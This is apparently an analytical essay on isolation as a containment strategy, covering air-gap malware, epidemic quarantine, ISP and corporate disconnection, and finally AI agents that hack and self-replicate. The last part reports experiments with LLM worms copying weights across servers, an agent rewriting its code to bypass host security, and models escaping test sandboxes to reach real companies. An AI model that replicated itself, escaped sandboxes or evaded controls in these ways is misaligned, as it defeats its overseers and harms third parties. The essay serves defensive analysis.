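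The Slovak security company ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 publicly known sets of malware built to attack air-gapped networks. All of them used USB drives to carry data across the gap and did some form of spying. According to SecurityWeek, the oldest sample dates from 2005, before Stuxnet. The review includes only discovered and published attacks, so it may miss methods that are harder to notice.

Most of these tools let an attacker operate an isolated computer remotely, though slowly. The malware copies stolen files to a USB drive and sends them to the attacker when somebody plugs the drive into an internet-connected computer. New commands can travel back on the same drive.

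In October 2024 ESET reported that a group called GoldenJackal had used USB drives to steal files from air-gapped government computers. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes at least three thefts from European governments. ESET's own report places the earlier attacks at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus and a later campaign, from 2022 to 2024, at a government organisation in Europe.

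USB malware also reaches places its makers never meant to attack. Check Point Research traced an early 2023 infection at a European hospital to malware from a Chinese spying group. An employee had shared a presentation by USB drive at a conference in Asia and brought the infected drive home. The hospital was probably not a target, and the case did not involve an air gap, but an infected drive could just as easily have been plugged into an isolated computer.

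Researchers have also sent data out of isolated computers without any drive or cable. *Jumping Air Gaps* (Schneier, 2018) lists laboratory demonstrations at Ben-Gurion University that used fan noise, changes in temperature and a blinking disk light, and one that worked through a metal cage designed to block radio signals. Most of these channels are very slow. The one based on heat carried about eight bits an hour, so a one-megabyte file would take more than a century to send. The computer also has to be infected already, so these channels do not explain how malware gets in. None of the 17 sets of malware that ESET reviewed relied on them.

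### What an air gap achieves

An air gap slows malware down because a person has to carry it across. Slammer, which spread over the internet, infected most vulnerable machines there within ten minutes. Stuxnet infected its first known companies in June and July 2009, and the centrifuges at Natanz broke between about November 2009 and January 2010. If Stuxnet broke them, it took up to seven months to cross the gap and do the damage, including the pauses built into the attack. Such a delay gives defenders far more time to notice malware, though nobody at Natanz is known to have noticed Stuxnet.

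An air gap also prevents the attacker from controlling the malware in real time. An intruder on an ordinary network can look around, try something and change plans within minutes. The makers of Stuxnet had to know in advance how the plant worked and build that knowledge into the worm. Langner concludes that they must have tested it on real centrifuges filled with uranium gas. Symantec estimated that the programming alone may have taken five to ten core developers six months. De Volkskrant reported a total cost of $1 billion to $2 billion, which some security experts doubt.

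Only part of that expense was due to the air gap, since Langner estimates that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack. Agent.btz required no detailed knowledge of its victims to enter classified networks. An air gap therefore makes precise sabotage much harder, but accidental infection still takes little effort.

An air gap does not slow malware that is already inside the isolated network. It may raise R there, because isolated machines often get security updates late. The network therefore still needs to be segmented.

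### Controlling what people carry in

Even a small risk per device adds up. Suppose a plant lets in ten USB drives or laptops a week, and one in a thousand carries malware that could infect its systems. Over a year's 520 devices, the chance that at least one brings in an infection is about 41%. If scanning catches 90% of infected devices, the chance falls to about 5%. Letting in only one device a week, without scanning, reduces the chance by the same amount, and it also works against malware that a scanner would not recognise.

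Anti-virus scanners mainly recognise malware that somebody has already identified. In 2007 an unknown person submitted the older version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many anti-virus programs, but the industry did not identify it as malware until six years later. Scanning is therefore useful against common infections like the one at the European hospital, but offers little protection against malware written for a single target.

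ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports, or at least limiting them to the machines that need them. It also advises cleaning every drive before use and preventing computers from running programs stored on removable drives. This last measure would block several of the techniques in its review, but it might not stop an infected project file, which the engineer's software opens as part of normal work.

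Closing one route across an air gap may leave others open. The Pentagon's ban on USB drives did not cover CDs, and in early 2010 Chelsea Manning, an American soldier, used them to copy hundreds of thousands of classified documents. This was a leak, but a disc can bring in malware just as easily.

A one-way link, or data diode, can reduce the need for drives. Its hardware can send data in only one direction, for example through an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. A power plant can use one to send readings to its head office, and no attacker can send anything back along the fibre. Unlike a firewall, it has no rules that an administrator could get wrong or an intruder could change.

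But a link that only sends data out cannot deliver updates, so somebody still has to carry them in. A secret archive might use a link that only lets data in, so that it can receive documents without releasing any. Malware can then arrive in a document, although it cannot send anything back through the link.

One-way links also don't stop a visitor from plugging a laptop directly into a controller. For this reason, Langner considers firewalls, data diodes and air gaps worthwhile but insufficient. A plant can reduce the risk by keeping its own laptops on site and requiring contractors to use them. Staff then have to maintain those laptops and still check the files that contractors bring.

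## Is it enough to isolate the infected?

Isolating only the infected is enough if defenders can do it before each one infects, on average, one other person or machine. Health workers managed this with SARS in 2003, because patients rarely passed the disease on before they were visibly ill. They seldom managed it with COVID-19, which often spreads before symptoms appear. When an infection spreads faster than anyone can detect it, defenders have to restrict every person or machine that might be infected, most of which are healthy.

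### How much hidden spread isolation can tolerate

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out when isolation can stop an outbreak. Let s be the share of transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms, either yet or at all. Let e be the share of patients whom officials isolate as soon as they fall ill. Isolation then lowers the reproduction number from R to

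R × (1 − e + e × s)

If isolation is perfect, e is 1 and the formula leaves R × s, the number of people each patient infects without showing symptoms. That number has to be below 1, so s has to be below 1/R. For an R of 3, less than a third of transmission can happen without symptoms. Delays make this harder, because a patient who waits two days for a hospital bed can infect others in the meantime. Fraser and colleagues count those infections as part of s.

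The ranges for SARS and smallpox below and the hidden share for influenza come from the paper. The R values for influenza and COVID-19 are round numbers for comparison.

| Disease | R | Hidden share of transmission | People infected per patient despite perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | Under 11% | Under 0.5 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | Up to 20% | Up to 2 |
| Pandemic influenza | 2 | 30 to 50% | 0.6 to 1 |
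| COVID-19 | 3 | 33 to 65% | 1 to 2 |

Isolation does not have to be perfect to control SARS. If R is 3 and 11% of transmission is hidden, isolating three quarters of patients lowers R to about 1, and isolating 90% lowers it to 0.6. Smallpox spreads more easily, so health workers might also have to trace and quarantine patients' contacts. Fraser and colleagues calculated that this would control smallpox even at the highest plausible R.

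Influenza is a borderline case. At an R of 2, perfect isolation could just about contain it, but isolating 90% of patients would leave R at 1.1 if half of transmission were hidden. Fraser and colleagues judged influenza very difficult to control even with contact tracing. They allowed for an R as high as 21, an upper limit from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school, so their judgment may be too pessimistic for a typical pandemic. But people with influenza are infectious for only three or four days, so someone who feels ill at work and stays until the evening spends part of that time unisolated.

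*Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* points out that the hidden share also changes once isolation begins. In the SARS example, each patient infects 0.33 people before symptoms and 2.67 afterwards. Isolating 90% of patients cuts the second number to 0.27, so the hidden share rises from 11% to 55% even though the outbreak is shrinking. Comparing this later share with the original R would wrongly suggest that isolation could not work.

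### How SARS ended without a vaccine

The first known SARS patient fell ill in southern China in November 2002. On 21 February 2003 an infected doctor spent a night at the Metropole Hotel in Hong Kong. Sixteen other guests and a visitor caught the virus and carried it to Hanoi, Toronto and Singapore, according to *How Change of Public Transportation Usage Reveals Fear of the SARS Virus*. SARS infected more than 8,000 people and killed about 800 before the WHO declared it contained in July.

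The amount of virus in patients peaked five to ten days after they fell ill, and detailed studies of case clusters had found no transmission from people without symptoms. Many patients were in hospital by the time they were most infectious, so hospitals were both the main danger and the best place to stop the disease.

A woman who had stayed at the Metropole died at home in Toronto, and her infected son then went into hospital, where more than 100 patients, staff and visitors caught SARS. According to *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*, strict precautions apparently stopped the spread. On 14 May WHO declared that SARS no longer affected Toronto, and officials relaxed the precautions. Within weeks a second outbreak began, again from hospital patients with unrecognised SARS. This resurgence, like the second waves of 1918, suggests that the precautions had worked.

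Several governments also quarantined people who might have been exposed, and the number of cases they found depended on whom they chose. Taiwan tried to confine more than 150,000 people to their homes, including patients' close contacts and travellers from affected areas. According to *Quarantine for SARS, Taiwan*, only 24 of them had SARS, or about one in 6,000. Taiwan's other 456 confirmed patients had not been in quarantine.

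Pang and colleagues reported in 2003 that 6.3% of 2,195 quarantined close contacts in five Beijing districts had fallen ill. The share ranged from 15% of spouses to 0.4% of contacts from work or school. Checking travellers for fever in Beijing was far less productive, finding 12 probable cases among almost 14 million people screened.

Toronto recommended quarantine to about 30,000 people during an outbreak of roughly 225 cases among its residents. That is about 130 people per case, and the number confined for each case found through quarantine was higher, because most cases were found in other ways. Nearly everyone cooperated. *Battling 21st-Century Scourges with a 14th-Century Toolbox* (Cetron and Simone, 2004) reports that officials issued only 27 enforcement orders and provided food, thermometers and financial help.

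If people with SARS infect nobody before they fall ill, confining them before then does not directly prevent infections. Quarantine can still help indirectly, because people whom nurses are already watching get to hospital sooner. In Taiwan, doctors diagnosed quarantined patients sooner after their first symptoms than other patients. A daily telephone call might have achieved much the same without confining anybody. Bondy, Russell and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying the impact of community quarantine on SARS transmission in Ontario*, noted that earlier reports on SARS had not measured how many infections quarantine prevented.

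The evidence is therefore much stronger for isolating patients and protecting hospitals than for mass quarantine. Fraser and colleagues attribute the control of SARS to the virus's moderate R and low infectiousness before symptoms, as well as to the effort made to contain it. Tognotti adds that SARS had a longer incubation period than influenza, which gave officials more time to act.

### Why isolation was not enough against COVID-19

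By most estimates, too much COVID-19 spread before symptoms for isolation alone to work. In 2020 Ferretti and colleagues studied 40 pairs of people in which one had infected the other, and estimated that between a third and a half of transmission happened before symptoms. *High infectiousness immediately before COVID-19 symptom onset* compares four models with central estimates from 49% to 65%, and the model that fitted the data best gave 65%. *The implications of silent transmission for the control of COVID-19 outbreaks* estimates that even if everyone with symptoms had isolated immediately, the virus would have infected more than a quarter of the population on average.

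Real isolation was much less complete. In Britain in the winter of 2020 to 2021, 42.5% of people with symptoms isolated fully. If the others take no precautions and half of transmission is hidden, that level of isolation reduces an R of 3 only to about 2.4. A general lockdown could reduce R much further because it does not depend on knowing who is infected.

Contact tracing can find infected people before they fall ill. If R is 3 and half of transmission is hidden, each patient still infects 1.5 others on average, even with perfect isolation. For the outbreak to shrink, tracers would have to find more than a third of those people before they infected anyone else. In practice they have to find more, because some patients never come forward and others wait days for a diagnosis.

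Hellewell and colleagues included such delays when they simulated early COVID-19 outbreaks in 2020. To control most outbreaks, tracers had to find more than 70% of contacts when R was 2.5 and more than 90% when it was 3.5. In the simulations, at most 30% of transmission happened before symptoms, so these targets are probably too low. Ferretti and colleagues concluded that tracing by telephone was too slow and proposed a mobile app that would alert contacts at once.

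Tracers can also work backwards to find the person who infected a patient, and then that person's other contacts. *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control* tests this in a model, but assumes that 90% of identified cases comply with isolation, more than twice the share who complied in Britain.

Tracing is much easier when R is only slightly above 1. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* simulates human outbreaks of bird flu with an R of 1.1. Tracing 40% of contacts, combined with self-isolation, cut the average outbreak from 41 cases to fewer than 10, even though 40% of infections caused no symptoms. General restrictions can therefore make tracing more effective by first lowering R and the number of patients whose contacts need tracing.

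Testing everyone is another way to find infected people without symptoms. In the autumn of 2020 Slovakia offered rapid tests to most of its population and required those who tested positive, and their households, to stay at home. Pavelka and colleagues (2021) found that the share testing positive fell by 58% within a week in the 45 counties that had two rounds of tests. Slovakia had also restricted contacts at the time, but in their model those restrictions alone could not account for the fall. People who skipped the test also had to stay at home, so the policy was partly a lockdown that exempted those who tested negative.

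### Restricting people by age or risk

COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people than to young ones. Some researchers therefore proposed restricting people according to their risk of dying, which officials could estimate from age without knowing who was infected. Acemoglu and colleagues found, in an epidemic model of the United States, that a long, strict lockdown of older people with looser rules for everyone else led to fewer deaths than a uniform lockdown with the same economic cost. The Great Barrington Declaration, which three epidemiologists and health researchers published in October 2020, went further by proposing that people at low risk resume normal life and build up immunity while society protected the vulnerable.

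Critics doubted that anyone could keep the two groups apart. Old people live with younger relatives and depend on carers, who would be catching the virus in large numbers. With an R of 3, an epidemic stops growing once two thirds of the population is immune. If a fifth of the population stays completely protected, about 83% of everyone else has to be immune to reach that level. Some of those people would become seriously ill, and immunity from infection can fade.

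Sweden's experience supports the critics. Its government aimed to protect old people while keeping most of society open, but many care-home residents died in the spring of 2020. An official commission concluded that December that the effort to protect them had largely failed, and the most important cause was probably the spread of the virus in society as a whole. This suggests that protecting old people is unlikely to work while the virus spreads freely around them. It does not rule out extra protection for them alongside general restrictions, which is closer to what Acemoglu and colleagues modelled.

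### Quarantining infected internet customers

An internet provider can isolate an infected device without waiting for its owner to agree. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues tested this with a European provider whose customers had cameras, routers or similar devices infected with Mirai (*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, 2019). The provider put some customers in a "walled garden", a connection that reached only 41 approved websites, including webmail, banking and security tools. Anyone who tried to browse elsewhere saw a page explaining the infection and how to remove it.

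Çetin and colleagues randomly assigned 123 customers to the walled garden, an email with the same advice, or no notice for 14 days. They counted a customer as clean if the infection had disappeared from the monitoring data by then and did not reappear in the next 21 days.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walled garden | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
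| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Among quarantined customers, 92% got rid of Mirai, compared with 74% of those who received no notice. The effect of quarantine is the difference, 18 percentage points, or about two thirds of the infections that would otherwise have remained. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only about 40 customers. Emailing customers made no detectable difference.

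Many infections disappeared without any notice to the customer because restarting or unplugging a device removes Mirai. The device remains vulnerable, though, and in laboratory tests Mirai reinfected some devices within minutes. But when Çetin and colleagues followed 97 other customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier, only 5% were infected again in the following five months, a result they could not fully explain.

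Customers could release themselves by filling in a form saying how they had fixed the problem, but only twice within 30 days. In a separate study of 1,208 quarantined customers, Çetin, Altena and colleagues found that 71% of those who used such a form had removed the infection during their first quarantine.

Finding the infected devices was harder than cleaning them. The provider relied on a daily list from Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation that monitors infected machines. Çetin and colleagues watched a large block of unused internet addresses, which infected devices contact when they scan at random. They saw around 150 infected addresses a day on the provider's consumer network, only about a tenth of which were on the Shadowserver list. So even a walled garden that worked perfectly would have left most infected devices connected on any given day.

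A daily list is also too slow for a fast worm. A machine infected with Code-Red infected another about every 20 minutes, so it could have infected dozens before the next list arrived. The infections a machine causes before it is detected matter in the same way as infections before symptoms in Fraser and colleagues' formula.

Providers also have little incentive to quarantine customers, because they pay for the help desk while much of the benefit goes to people on other networks. This provider never quarantined its business customers, and only 58% of them were clean after 14 days.

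### When a company disconnects its own systems

A company under attack also has to choose between isolating the machines it knows are infected and disconnecting every machine that might be. In 2025, three large British companies shut down some of their own systems to contain intruders. The intruders were people moving from machine to machine, not self-spreading worms, but the companies still had to decide how much to disconnect before they knew how far the attack had gone.

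| Company | Attack | What it shut down | Main disruption | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-op | Entered and detected on 25 April | Remote access after two days, then one network zone about a week after the attack began | About two weeks of manual food ordering | £107 million in profit |
| Marks and Spencer (M&S) | Entered on 17 April, detected on 19 April | Many systems, including online orders | About six weeks without online orders | £300 million in profit, before insurance |
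| Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) | Late August | Its internal IT systems | About five weeks without production | £1.9 billion across the British economy |

The attackers got into Co-op by impersonating an employee and getting the account's password reset. In the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Rob Elsey, the company's digital chief, said its defences had detected suspicious activity on the account within minutes. Staff at first locked only the accounts they knew to be compromised, and two days later they restricted remote access.

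The following Thursday, software inside the network tried to contact a website controlled by the attackers, probably to fetch ransomware (malware that, like WannaCry, encrypts files for a ransom). Co-op's defences blocked the address. But machines in that part of the network were contacting websites about 4,000 times a minute, and staff could not be sure that their list included every dangerous address. So they stopped all communication in the zone, kept it cut off for about a week and rebuilt about 40 important machines.

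The attackers gave a similar account. BBC's *'They yanked their own plug'* reports that they were angry with Co-op for taking its systems offline before they could install ransomware. They also said they had been in the network for some time before anyone noticed, which conflicts with Co-op's account. They still copied members' personal data. Co-op (2026) attributes £285 million in lost revenue and £107 million in lost profit to restricting its own systems. Its shops stayed open and its online business and payment systems kept working, partly because it had already divided its network.

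M&S noticed the attackers two days after they got in. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that old and new systems were hard to separate because they were so interconnected. He named DragonForce, a ransomware operation, as one of the parties involved. Press reports said the attackers had encrypted servers, but M&S did not tell MPs what was encrypted.

Like Co-op, M&S had chosen to shut systems down, and it said that the attack left more than half of them unaffected. Comparing the two companies therefore doesn't show whether disconnecting is better than staying connected. M&S lost about £10 million in profit for each week without online orders. In M&S's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026), adjusted profit fell by £210 million even after £100 million from insurers. Without the insurance money, the fall would have been about £310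 million, close to the company's original estimate, though other things also affected that year's profit. M&S separately reported a further £131 million in costs from the attack.

JLR's factories stopped on 1 September, according to *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025). On 23 September JLR extended the pause until 1 October (*Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025), and it announced a limited restart a week after that. The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) calls the hack a ransomware attack and reports that investigators suspect Russian involvement.

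The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a non-profit organisation that assesses major attacks, estimated the loss to British organisations at between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion. It put JLR's own loss at £108 million per week without production, or about £540 million over five weeks. Most of the total therefore came from the slow recovery and losses at suppliers and dealers. The centre suggested that JLR had shut down because attackers had reached, or might soon reach, the systems that run its factories. It had few technical details, so nobody outside the company can judge whether a narrower shutdown would have been enough.

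Co-op acted fastest, but that may not be why it lost the least. The companies also differed in how well they had divided their networks, how far the attackers had got and how much of the business could run on paper. M&S sells a third of its clothing and homeware online, and a car factory cannot work by hand. The losses are not comparable either, because JLR's figure includes thousands of other businesses and the other two figures cover only the company itself.

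These three examples also come only from attacks that became public. Norman told MPs that M&S had reason to believe two other large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without reporting them. Companies that contained an intruder by isolating a few machines may have had no reason to announce it.

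## Would cutting connections slow a replicating AI?

Cutting connections would probably slow an AI system that replicates across computers. In two experiments in 2026, AI agents spread from machine to machine, taking from about an hour to most of a working day to make each new copy. The Slammer worm spread much faster, with infections doubling within seconds. Slower spread gives defenders time to disconnect machines, though an AI agent can also look for another route when one closes. Neither experiment tested disconnection, so its likely effect can only be inferred from how the agents spread.

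### Two experiments with AI worms

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model was open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers it needs to run. It fitted on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models. The worm examined each machine and used the model to work out a way in, whereas ordinary worms carry fixed methods of attack.

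Researchers released the worm 15 times into a closed network of 33 virtual machines, which stood in for servers, office computers and smart devices. In seven days it copied itself to 20.4 machines on average, and it took about five days to reach half the network. Only 44% of its attempts to break in succeeded. Most of the others failed because the model wrote faulty code, but other copies of the worm could try the same machine again.

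The test conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, the network was not divided into segments, and no security software tried to stop an attack. In the main runs, the experimenters provided a pool of GPUs that all the copies shared, so the worm did not have to install the model on machines it took over. In a separate test, it succeeded in installing the model in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues note that a worm starting with a single GPU might spread more slowly.

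In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research told agents to break into a server, copy a model's weights and supporting software to it, and start the model there. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret, so agents running on those models installed an open-weight model called Qwen instead of copying themselves.

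| Model running the agent | What it copied | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen | 6% (2 of 36) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen | 81% (29 of 36) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen | 33% (12 of 36) |
| Qwen, 122 billion parameters | Itself | 19% (9 of 47) |
| Qwen, 27 billion parameters | Itself | 33% (16 of 48) |

The smaller Qwen model also copied itself across four countries without human help. It started in Canada and copied itself to a server in the United States. That copy then copied itself to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy to one in India. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, or just over 50 minutes each. Air and colleagues describe one such chain, which shows that it can happen but not how often it would happen.

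Their targets were even easier than Guan's. Each server ran a web application with one simple flaw, and the application stored the login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. The agents also did not have to work out which server to attack.

### Why 13,000 copies is an upper bound

Palisade also published a simulator that extrapolates from these results. The simulator's highest figure, according to the website Live in the Future, is 13,000 copies in twelve hours, for Claude Opus 4.6 under "theoretical maximum conditions". A simple calculation gives about the same number. If every copy attacks a new machine every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, the number of copies grows 1.81-fold each round, and one copy becomes about 13,000 after 16 rounds, or twelve hours.

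The first problem is that 81% is Opus 4.6's success rate, but the copies it installed were Qwen. If those copies had to continue on their own, they would succeed at Qwen's rate. At 33%, one copy becomes about 100 in twelve hours, and at 19% it becomes about 16. Even these estimates may be too high, because the larger Qwen model's success rate fell to 9% on the second hop and 6% on the third. The copies could do better if they kept using Opus over the internet, but Anthropic could then cut off their access.

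The simulator also assumes agents would spread as effectively in the real world as in the test, according to The Decoder. The worm would need 13,000 machines that were as badly protected as Palisade's, had suitable GPUs and were easy to find. Air and colleagues think finding such machines would probably be the main obstacle. Palisade presents the figure as an upper bound rather than a forecast.

### How much time would a barrier buy?

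Suppose nevertheless that the number of copies doubles every 50 minutes. By the delay formula, a barrier that stops 90% of break-ins delays the worm by 2 hours 46 minutes, and one that stops 99% delays it by about five and a half hours. Either barrier would delay Slammer by less than a minute. Five and a half hours is enough for staff to disconnect an office or a data link by hand, but not to repair a large network. To delay the worm by a week, a barrier would in practice have to stop every break-in.

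The formula fits Guan and colleagues' experiment badly because their worm did not keep doubling. It spread at a roughly constant rate at first, about one new machine every seven hours, then slowed as it ran out of easy targets. One likely reason it did not keep doubling is that the copies shared a fixed pool of GPUs, so doubling the copies did not double their computing power.

As with Ebola in Congo in 2026, a barrier causes a much longer delay when arrivals come at a steady rate than when they grow exponentially. If a worm would otherwise break into a network every seven hours, blocking 99% of its break-ins extends the average wait to about a month. But a real worm could start to grow exponentially as it captured more GPUs, so defenders could not count on having a month.

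Slow spread also makes it easier to isolate infected machines one by one. Early in the experiment, one copy took about seven hours to produce another, so defenders who disconnected each infected machine sooner than that would have kept R below 1. For Code-Red, the limit was about 20 minutes. The smaller Qwen model needed about 50 minutes per attempt and succeeded a third of the time, so its limit would be about two and a half hours.

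### Moving a large file

Slammer fitted into a single packet of data. An AI model takes up many gigabytes, so the speed of a connection can limit how fast it spreads. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 54 gigabytes. Developers often compress models to about 4 bits per parameter, at some cost in quality. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's experiment took up about 119 gigabytes. If the transfer can use the whole connection, it takes about this long:

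| Connection speed | 27 billion parameters at 16 bits (54 GB) | The same model at 4 bits (13.5 GB) | Palisade's larger model (119 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 7 minutes | 2 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 72 minutes | 18 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 12 hours | 3 hours | 26 hours |

Limiting the speed of a connection can therefore help even when an organisation cannot close it. If a 10 Mbit/s limit lengthened each hop from 50 minutes to nearly 13 hours, a 99% barrier would delay the worm by about three and a half days instead of five and a half hours. The limit would also slow backups and other large transfers, so administrators would need to exempt some machines.

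A worm can get around such a limit by downloading the model from somewhere else. In some of Palisade's runs, the agents downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, without anyone suggesting it. Most office computers don't need to download large models, so blocking those downloads would cause little disruption.

A small machine does not need its own copy of the model. In Guan and colleagues' design, infected machines without GPUs sent prompts to infected machines with GPUs. These messages are tiny compared with the model, so a speed limit would hardly affect them.

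However, under this arrangement, an AI worm on a small machine cannot plan its next attack if it loses contact with every machine that runs the model, unlike Stuxnet, which needed no outside instructions. Guan and colleagues' worm could switch to another GPU if one became unavailable, so defenders would have to cut off the whole group of small machines from all infected GPUs. If the group itself contained an infected GPU, the worm could continue there.

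### Closing one route at a time

Closing one port or installing one fix was enough to protect a machine from WannaCry. Guan and colleagues' worm could try a different weakness if its first attempt failed. It could also read about flaws published after the model's training ended and use them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with such flaws.

A barrier may leak more as this kind of worm finds other ways through. A filter that stops 99% of break-ins on the first day might later stop only 90%, which would halve the delay to 2 hours 46 minutes if the worm doubles every 50 minutes. Allowing only approved connections should hold up better than blocking specific ports, because it also closes routes nobody has thought of. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks for this reason, but did not test how much it would have slowed their worm.

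The barrier also has to be somewhere the worm cannot change it. Guan and colleagues saw their agent rewrite its own code, sometimes to get past security controls on its host machine, so they enforced containment from outside the virtual machines. For the same reason, a separate firewall in an office is safer than a program on an infected computer, which an intruder with administrator rights can switch off.

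### A hardened network

Stronger models can break into much better protected networks than those in the two experiments. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it.

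The network had separate corporate, management and research domains, and the goal was to take control of the research domain. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes.

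The test provides weaker evidence about barriers between networks than one might expect, because a mistake in the router's settings removed one of the main barriers. The models had no passwords, but they could contact protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute plans to test breaking in from outside and moving around inside separately in its next version.

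The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. A company whose staff noticed the intruder could have used those 15 hours to disconnect the research systems. But the institute thinks the models can probably do more than they showed in this test.

The models did not copy themselves to the machines they attacked, so the result covers only the first half of what a replicating AI has to do. OpenAI keeps their weights secret, so a worm could use the models only by stealing the weights or by contacting OpenAI's service, where the company could cut it off. But if open-weight models become as capable, many networks that would have resisted Guan and colleagues' worm will no longer be safe.

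Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC's advice included exposing fewer systems to the internet, a mild form of disconnection.

### Would anyone notice?

Sceptics point out that these worms would be easy to spot on a well-defended network. Air and colleagues themselves list warning signs: large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, new programs running the model and scans for other machines. Their servers had no intrusion detection or other defences. Guan and colleagues chose not to design their worm to hide, and it left consistent traces, such as reusing stolen passwords on several machines.

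Others doubt the experiments show much that is new. O'Reilly says in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that malware has copied itself for decades, and that the only new part is doing so with a language model running on the infected machines. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using AI agents to automate known techniques.

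That is closer to what companies have seen so far. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited a new kind of weakness. People launched these attacks, and Martin does not mention AI systems copying themselves.

The warning signs help only if somebody is looking for them. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, by which time Guan and colleagues' worm would have spread through most of its test network. A 54-gigabyte transfer would stand out at a law firm, but it may look routine at a company that develops AI, which is also where a worm is most likely to find GPUs. A future worm could also limit its transfers or try to hide them, though that would slow its spread.

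### When isolated tests were not isolated

It would be safer to keep a dangerous AI system from reaching other computers in the first place. AI companies try to do this by testing their models' hacking abilities in closed environments called sandboxes. Several sandboxes failed in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI later said that GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved.

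Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during tests. In September it published an assessment that added a fourth, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed until August. An outside partner had built all the tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environments connected. As at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 2003, people had relied on a separation that did not exist.

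Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means. None of Anthropic's four incidents was an attempt to spread. Each run involved a single copy of a model, and Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing anything beyond their assigned task. But it concluded that they had acted recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

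Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now requires hacking tests to run without internet access by default, and testers must check the isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for ways out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Software monitors for escape attempts in real time, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless somebody has approved it.

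OpenAI's published measures concern its models' behaviour more than their connections. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that it monitors everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and that the model had to pass an evaluation before employees could use it.

Even under Anthropic's new rules, a test environment usually has one connection left, because the model runs on the company's servers and has to send its commands to the sandbox. The rules allow only this connection and require the passwords for it to be kept outside the sandbox. The barrier is closer to a very strict firewall than to an air gap, and people can still misconfigure it. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found several such mistakes that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

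## Could shutting data centers or the internet contain a replicating AI?

Shutting data centers could contain a replicating AI that needs their large machines, provided the authorities can find the ones it is using. Shutting them would do far less against a model that runs on an ordinary office or gaming computer. Shutting down the internet would slow both kinds, but copies already running would keep running, and the people hunting them would lose much of their ability to communicate.

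*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that an off switch works as a safeguard for a model on known machines. If the model is running elsewhere, people have to notice the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without causing greater harm. How hard the machines are to trace depends largely on what hardware the AI needs.

### How much hardware one copy needs

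The compute footprint of an AI system is the hardware needed to run one copy. Memory usually sets the minimum, because a model runs very slowly unless its weights fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of this memory.

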